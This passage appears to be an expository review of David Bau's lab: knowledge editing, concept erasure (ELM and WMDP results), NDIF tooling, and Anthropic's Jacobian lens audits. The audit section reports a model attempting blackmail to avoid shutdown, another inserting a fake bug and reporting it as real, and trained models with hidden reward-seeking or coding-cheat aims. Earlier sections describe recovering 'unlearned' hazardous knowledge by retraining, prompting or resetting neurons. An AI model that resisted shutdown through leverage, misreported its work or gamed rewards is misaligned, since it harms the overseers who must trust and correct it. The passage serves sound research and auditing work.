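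More recent evidence also suggests that models spread facts widely. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched off neurons in language models. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, they had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove the fact, according to a Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). That may be why Knowledge Neurons, which edits only a few neurons, did so badly on CounterFact.

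The neurons involved were still interpretable, because most represented concepts related to the fact. Disabling the neurons that help a model name Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude* made it name Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer. ROME doesn't need a fact to be stored in a few neurons, since its update can change an entire matrix in a layer. But Shone and Dunlap also found that a model recalls a fact through several paths, which fits MEMIT's edits to many layers better than ROME's edit to one.

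### Erasing a concept from an image model

Editing gives a model a new answer to one question. Concept erasure tries to remove a whole subject, such as an artist's style or knowledge of biological weapons. The lab's first method for this, ESD (2023), works on diffusion models, which produce a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. At each step the model predicts the noise. Its prediction with a prompt such as "Van Gogh", compared with its prediction without any prompt, shows which way the prompt pushes the picture. ESD trains a copy of the model to move in the opposite direction whenever the prompt names the concept:

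new prediction = n(no prompt) − η × [n(concept) − n(no prompt)]

Here n is the original model's noise prediction and η sets the strength. The original model supplies the training signal, so the method needs no new pictures.

UCE, which followed, needs no training. It changes the matrices through which the prompt enters an image model, using a formula that generalises those of ROME and MEMIT. The formula treats the text vector for an artist's name as a key and assigns it the value of something neutral, such as "art", while preserving the values of a list of other concepts. The 2020 work on church towers had used the same idea in image generators, before ROME and MEMIT applied it to language models.

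The ESD paper said that users could not circumvent the method even if they had the model's weights, because it alters the weights themselves. This was an advantage over filters that screen finished pictures, which are easy to remove from a program. But the erasure was not reliably permanent, and later work repeatedly recovered concepts from models that were supposed to have lost them. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), members of the lab distinguished methods that merely stop a prompt from leading the model to a concept from methods that come close to removing it, by making the model less likely to draw it under any circumstances.

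### ELM and language models

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, adapted ESD's idea to text. Their method, ELM, relies on a model's ability to tell expert writing from a novice's. They run the original model on texts about a dangerous subject with two different introductions. One, c−, presents the writer as a specialist in bioweapons, and the other, c+, as a novice who knows nothing about them. They then train the model towards the distribution

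P*(x) ∝ P(x) × (P(x | c+) / P(x | c−))^η

where P(x) is the original probability of the next token x and η again sets the strength. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technical term and a vague word each have a probability of 0.5. The expert introduction changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, and the novice introduction to 0.2 and 0.8. With η = 1, the technical term gets 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 and the vague word 0.5 × 4 = 2. After rescaling so that they add up to 1, the technical term has a probability of about 0.06.

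A second part of the training preserves the model's predictions on unrelated text. A third keeps its writing fluent, though larger models turned out not to need it. The team trains only small matrices added to the early layers. They cite the ROME paper among their reasons for expecting to find knowledge there, and in their own tests, early layers worked best.

The main test was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Random guessing scores 25 per cent. The comparison method, RMU, scrambles a model's activations when the model processes text about the subject being erased. Lower scores are better in the first two columns, and higher scores are better in the last.

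| Model | Method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None | 71.3% | 46.7% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | RMU | 46.2% | 31.9% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | ELM | 32.2% | 27.2% | 61.6% |

The two methods perform nearly equally on Zephyr, but ELM does better on the Llama models. It also worked on Llama 3 70B, lowering the biosecurity score from 82.4 to about 33 per cent. Gandikota and colleagues write that models edited with ELM discuss the erased subject more fluently than models edited with rival methods, but their results support this only for Zephyr. RMU's text scored better on both 8-billion-parameter Llama models.

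Other researchers have since used ELM as a baseline for new methods. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) compares it with RMU and a new method, K-FADE, on everyday requests unrelated to the erased subjects. ELM slightly changed the model's answers to nearly all of these requests. RMU and K-FADE left most answers unchanged but altered a few drastically, sometimes into gibberish.

### Hidden or removed?

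ELM's target describes how a model should write, so a model that still had all its knowledge of bioweapons could meet it perfectly by writing as a novice would. Because a model's answers alone are weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, Gandikota and colleagues also looked for traces of it in the model's inner layers and attacked the model with adversarial prompts. They report that ELM held up well. Tests of other methods show why such checks are necessary.

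凤凰网 reports that in October 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger took models that had supposedly forgotten a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the rest, which could not be inferred from the retraining facts. Accuracy returned to 88 per cent of its level before the unlearning, so the knowledge must have survived in the weights. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study that recovered forgotten facts without retraining, by changing the questions and using strategic prompts. The study succeeded in up to 84.3 per cent of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

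Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined what unlearning had done to 23 public models that various methods had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the answers, instead of asking it for a letter from A to D. According to 凤凰网, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had been able to answer before unlearning. Some of the models had scored close to chance on the ordinary test.

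The researchers found two ways in which the training had hidden the knowledge. In some models, including those trained with the methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test, text about cybersecurity acted as a trigger that disrupted the later computation. Other models seemed to reach the answer about halfway through their layers and then suppress it near the output. In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought some of the right answers back to first place.

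Shone and Dunlap also tested K-FADE and CUT. CUT comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also introduced the questions. In that paper, CUT lowered Zephyr's cybersecurity score to 24.9 per cent, about what guessing would give. When Shone and Dunlap removed a single direction from the activations of models treated with these two methods, the right answer ranked first on 72 to 84 per cent of questions, up from 32 to 47 per cent.

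The press report names six of the methods in the study, and ELM is not among them, so these results don't count directly against the lab's method. But they weaken the main evidence for it, because low scores on the same multiple-choice questions did not reliably show what the other models had lost. Knowledge that stays hidden in a model may be safe enough behind a company's chat service, where users can only type prompts, but anyone who downloads an open model's weights can retrain it or reset its neurons.

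*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2025) suggests that deeper erasure may be possible, and partly answers Hase and colleagues. It compares several ways of choosing which parts of a model to retrain, using CounterFact and a set of sports facts. The choice greatly affected how well the unlearning withstood attempts to recover the facts, and some of the localised edits disrupted the underlying knowledge more than any of the alternatives did. Knowing where a model handles a fact may therefore help to remove it, provided that the method of locating it identifies the mechanism of recall and not just the parts that affect the output.

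## NDIF and the use of the lab's work in alignment

Tracing, editing and erasure all require access to a model's activations or weights. Companies that sell access to models such as Claude and ChatGPT let customers send and receive text, but not see or change the model's internals. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, allow this, but the largest are expensive to run. A model with 530 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte of graphics memory, so a researcher has to split it across many processors before starting an experiment.

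In *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues measured the effect on research by checking which models 184 interpretability papers had studied. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent used models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gives 25 per cent. In 2019 and 2020, the median newly released open model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

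The lab built two tools to narrow this gap. NNsight is a software library for writing experiments on a model's internals, and NDIF is a service that runs those experiments on a shared copy of a large model.

### One request, step by step

In an example from the paper, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in one MLP layer to a value of 10. The change makes the model invert its meaning and continue with a word such as "lie". On NDIF, the experiment goes through five steps:

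1. The researcher writes the change in ordinary Python code, inside a block that NNsight records instead of running. The researcher's computer needs only an outline of the model, with the names and sizes of its parts but no weights.
2. When the block ends, NNsight turns the recording into an intervention graph. This is a list of the values to read from the model, the calculations to do with them, and the places to write the results back. A graph can't use a value from late in the run to change something earlier.
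3. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a text file. NDIF puts it in a queue for the right model, which is already in memory. If the model is split across several processors, each one receives the whole graph but holds only a slice of the weights.
4. The model processes the prompt. Whenever it reaches a part that the graph mentions, the server carries out the researcher's operations there.
5. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving, in this case the final scores for the next word.

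The graph changes a single run but not the stored weights, so the next user gets the original model. In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, users take turns on one loaded copy. The team planned to later let several users share a single run by giving each a separate slice of the batch.

Before NDIF, Anthropic already had an internal system for remote access to a model's internals, called Garçon, by 2021. Garçon lets researchers run any code, which makes it unsafe for them to share a copy of the model, so each user needs a separate one. NDIF accepts only intervention graphs, so users can safely share a copy, which makes the service cheap enough to offer to the public.

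### Speed and alternatives

On a researcher's own machine, NNsight is no faster than similar libraries. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on 32 "Mary and John" sentences in Llama 3.1 8B. NNsight, TransformerLens, pyvene and Bau's older library baukit all took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds. TransformerLens took about 21 seconds to load the model, compared with 6 for NNsight, probably because TransformerLens first converts the weights to a standard format. It also handles only transformer language models, while NNsight works with any network written in PyTorch, a common programming framework. The team concludes that people with their own hardware should choose a library for its features and ease of use.

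The team compared NDIF with an ordinary computing cluster, using models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and found that patching was faster on NDIF for models of 3 billion parameters or more. Loading time on the cluster grew almost in proportion to the model's size. NDIF's models were already loaded, and sending the request added a roughly constant delay.

They also tested Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each hold a few layers of a model. Petals and NDIF produced ordinary output at about the same speed, but NDIF was much faster at patching, because Petals has to send the activations to the researcher's computer and back for each change.

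### Who uses the tools

The US National Science Foundation gave the project $9 million in 2024. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service now runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, with Nvidia H200 and A40 processors. The service is free for researchers and teachers with a US affiliation or collaborator. Anyone can use NNsight on their own hardware, and a web application called Workbench lets users run experiments without writing code. The largest model in the 2024 paper was Llama 3.1 405B, which outside researchers tried in a pilot programme.

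Some people cite the 2024 paper without having used NDIF's tools, so NDIF's catalogue of papers that used them is a better measure of how widely the tools are used. NDIF asks users to report new papers by email. The catalogue is NDIF's own record of its success, but readers can check an entry against the paper's code.

Other evidence comes from people who built on the tools. Zhengxuan Wu, one of pyvene's developers, made a version of the library that runs on NNsight. Callum McDougall wrote an NNsight tutorial for ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers. A European counterpart, eDIF, tested the same approach in a 2025 pilot with 16 researchers, on a cluster in Ansbach, Germany. The project closest to alignment is a 2026 lie-detection contest with Cadenza Labs, a safety research group. All of this adoption is in research and teaching, and much of it began with the lab or its partners.

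NDIF can't reach closed models such as Claude, a limitation that matters a great deal for safety. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that companies could offer the same kind of access without giving away their weights, and encourage them to do so. Until they do, only a company's own staff, or people it invites, can run such experiments on its models. Evidence that the lab's ideas affect frontier safety work therefore has to come from the companies.

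### From relations to the Jacobian lens

One of the lab's ideas can be followed into Anthropic. Hernandez and colleagues (2024), including Bau, studied how a language model gets from a subject to one of its attributes, such as from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". The model does this through many layers of complicated calculation. Hernandez and colleagues asked whether one simple formula could replace them:

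o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the model's vector for the subject, o is its vector for the answer, and W and b stay the same for every subject of a given relation, such as "plays the instrument". To find W, they used the Jacobian, a matrix in which each entry is the rate at which one number in the output changes as one number in the input changes.

These rates differ from subject to subject, so the researchers averaged them over a few examples. In a made-up example, raising one number in s by 0.1 raises one number in o by 0.3 for Miles Davis and by 0.1 for Louis Armstrong. The rates are 3 and 1, so the matching entry in W is their average, 2. The formula predicted the model's answers well for some relations but poorly for others, even where the model answered correctly.

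Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which its researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), also averages Jacobians, but over far more varied text. For each layer l, the team calculates how a small change in the running vector at one position affects the model's final vectors at that position and all later ones. They average the result over positions and 1,000 prompts to get a single matrix J(l). To read a running vector h, they compute

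lens(h) = softmax(U × norm(J(l)h))

where U is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its last vector into scores for words, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the words that h tends to make the model say, now or later. If J(l) is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the formula becomes the older logit lens.

The map from Hernandez and colleagues takes a subject to an attribute for one relation, while Anthropic's takes any activation to the model's output for text in general. The Anthropic team say they use a different Jacobian but follow "the same principle" of averaging. They also credit the logit lens and the tuned lens, which trains a matrix to predict the output. In their comparisons, the tuned lens tended to show only the coming answer and skip the model's intermediate steps. They write that using an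 average Jacobian instead of a trained predictor was important to their results. The lab's work was therefore one of several useful contributions to Anthropic's lens.

Changing the lens directions in a model's activations could also change its answers. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". They then replaced the soccer direction in its activations with the rugby direction, and the model answered "Rugby". In a broader test, they split the vectors for various concepts into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance. Swapping it put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

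### What the audits found

The Anthropic team applied the lens to a test in which Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant with access to a company's email. The assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" at the emails about the affair and "survival" at the shutdown notice. It also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the situation as artificial.

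To see whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed the lens directions for 28 such words and word fragments. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model stated in its reasoning that this was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs, up from none. It still refused on ethical grounds in most runs, so recognising the test accounts for only part of its good behaviour.

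This is safety use, but a simpler method had already suggested the same conclusion. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's pre-release audit of Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to zero. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had made the best vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Nanda and colleagues also warn that such an intervention can have side effects that are hard to distinguish from the effect of removing the awareness, and this applies equally to the lens experiment.

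Other cases came from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert a fake one and report it as real. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed its plan, and "fake" before the model wrote anything about deception.

The researchers also tested two models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. One had a hidden aim of pleasing the reward models used in training. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even when the user asked for a sum or a banana bread recipe. They never appeared in a normal model, and the logit lens did not detect them in the misaligned one. The other model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Words such as "trick" and "secretly" appeared when it began to answer harmless coding requests, but not other kinds of requests.

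These two results are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers knew what was wrong with each model and counted words that matched, which an auditor of a new model couldn't do. In the second model, the deceptive words appeared after it was trained on documents about cheating, before the training on coding tasks in which it learned to cheat. The words may therefore partly reflect those documents rather than the model's intentions.

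The lens also influenced a training experiment. The team trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections if someone interrupted a task, then tested it without interruptions. On 27 cases in which an agent had faked a software bug, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the lens directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised it back to 0.22. The paper does not present this training as part of how Anthropic trains its products.

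The team list several limits. The lens can name only concepts that fit in one token, so "prompt injection" (hidden instructions in a document) appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, and some lists make no sense to a reader. It shows little of use in roughly the first third of the layers. Most importantly for safety, the researchers found that automatic processing can bypass the representations the lens detects, and they expect that well-practised misbehaviour might do the same.

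Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found a further problem with averaging over so much text. Some positions contribute very noisy sensitivities that corrupt the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. The J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

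### Other routes into safety work

The lab's own research has also moved closer to safety. Sparse feature circuits (2024), a method by Sam Marks, Bau and others, builds circuits from sparse autoencoder features instead of attention heads or neurons. In one test, they trained a classifier to distinguish nurses from professors using biographies in which every nurse was a woman and every professor was a man. A person then looked through the features the classifier relied on and removed those related to gender. This made the classifier much better at judging profession alone. The Anthropic team cite sparse feature circuits alongside their own attribution graphs as methods that use Jacobians to connect features.

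In 2025, Zhao, Bau and colleagues found that language models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. Steering a model towards "harmful" made it treat harmless requests as dangerous, while steering it towards refusal made it decline requests without changing its judgement of whether they were harmful. Some jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. A monitor could therefore check for the harmfulness signal even when the model complies. The team built one that performed about as well as a dedicated safety classifier.

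The lab also has a direct link to a frontier company's safety work through Marks, who moved from the lab to Anthropic. He was the last author of *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a May 2026 Anthropic paper by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues. Their method trains one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used it in the audit of Opus 4.6 and found that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Marks also led the study that produced the model with the hidden aim. His move from the lab doesn't make these methods the lab's. The autoencoders depend on reinforcement learning between two language models, which has no close precedent in causal tracing or ROME.

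### Is interpretability useful for alignment?

Two of the largest industrial teams have changed their minds about how interpretability can help. Google DeepMind's team used to aim for complete reverse-engineering, an account of everything a network computes. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that they had turned to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. They now test progress on measurable tasks, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model, and try simple methods like prompting before inventing new ones. They were disappointed by how little reverse-engineering had achieved, though they don't say it is useless.

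Only some of their reasons concern the lab's tools. One is self-repair by backup components, which makes the results of causal interventions, including causal tracing and the search for function vector heads, hard to interpret. Their disappointment with sparse autoencoders also applies to sparse feature circuits, which are built from them, but not to ROME or function vectors. They also complain that most methods work poorly on models that reason at length and use tools. This criticism applies to the whole field, but especially to causal tracing and function vectors, whose standard tests use prompts of a sentence or a few word pairs. NDIF makes larger models available but does not solve this problem.

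Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later, for partly different reasons. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now favours research likely to affect safety work within 18 months, partly because demand for such work is growing. Newer models solve more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may catch fewer problems, and investigations of real incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team is focusing less on complete explanations and making more use of models' internals.

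Some researchers think this emphasis on quick results is a mistake. In the replies to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, and that asking for a plan discourages such discoveries. Another answered that most progress comes from small steps. A third, who had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". None of these arguments is specific to Bau's lab, which has done both kinds of work.

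Bau's case for the field rests on transparency and public access, and doesn't depend on complete reverse-engineering. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, including Bau, compare NDIF to the shared instruments of other sciences, which let many groups do work that none could afford alone. They expect it to help outsiders audit AI systems, but warn that the same access could help people exploit a model's weaknesses. Anthropic's blackmail experiment illustrates the need for outside audits. Outsiders can try the Jacobian lens on open models through Neuronpedia, a public website, but they can't repeat the experiment on Sonnet 4.5. They can use open models to test whether a method works in general, but not whether a company has used it properly on its own products.

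Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic about understanding networks themselves. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Counting positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. In an image network whose last layer had once seemed almost unreadable, ordinary design improvements made 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

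If this is right, it supports Bau's 2017 approach in *Network Dissection*, which matched single units with concepts, and weakens the case for sparse autoencoders. It is a better response to DeepMind's pessimism about the field than to the doubts about patching, because a network with readable neurons can still repair itself when researchers disable some of them. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. DeepMind's team would also ask whether readable neurons help with a practical task. Shone and Dunlap's recovery of supposedly forgotten answers is one sign that they can.
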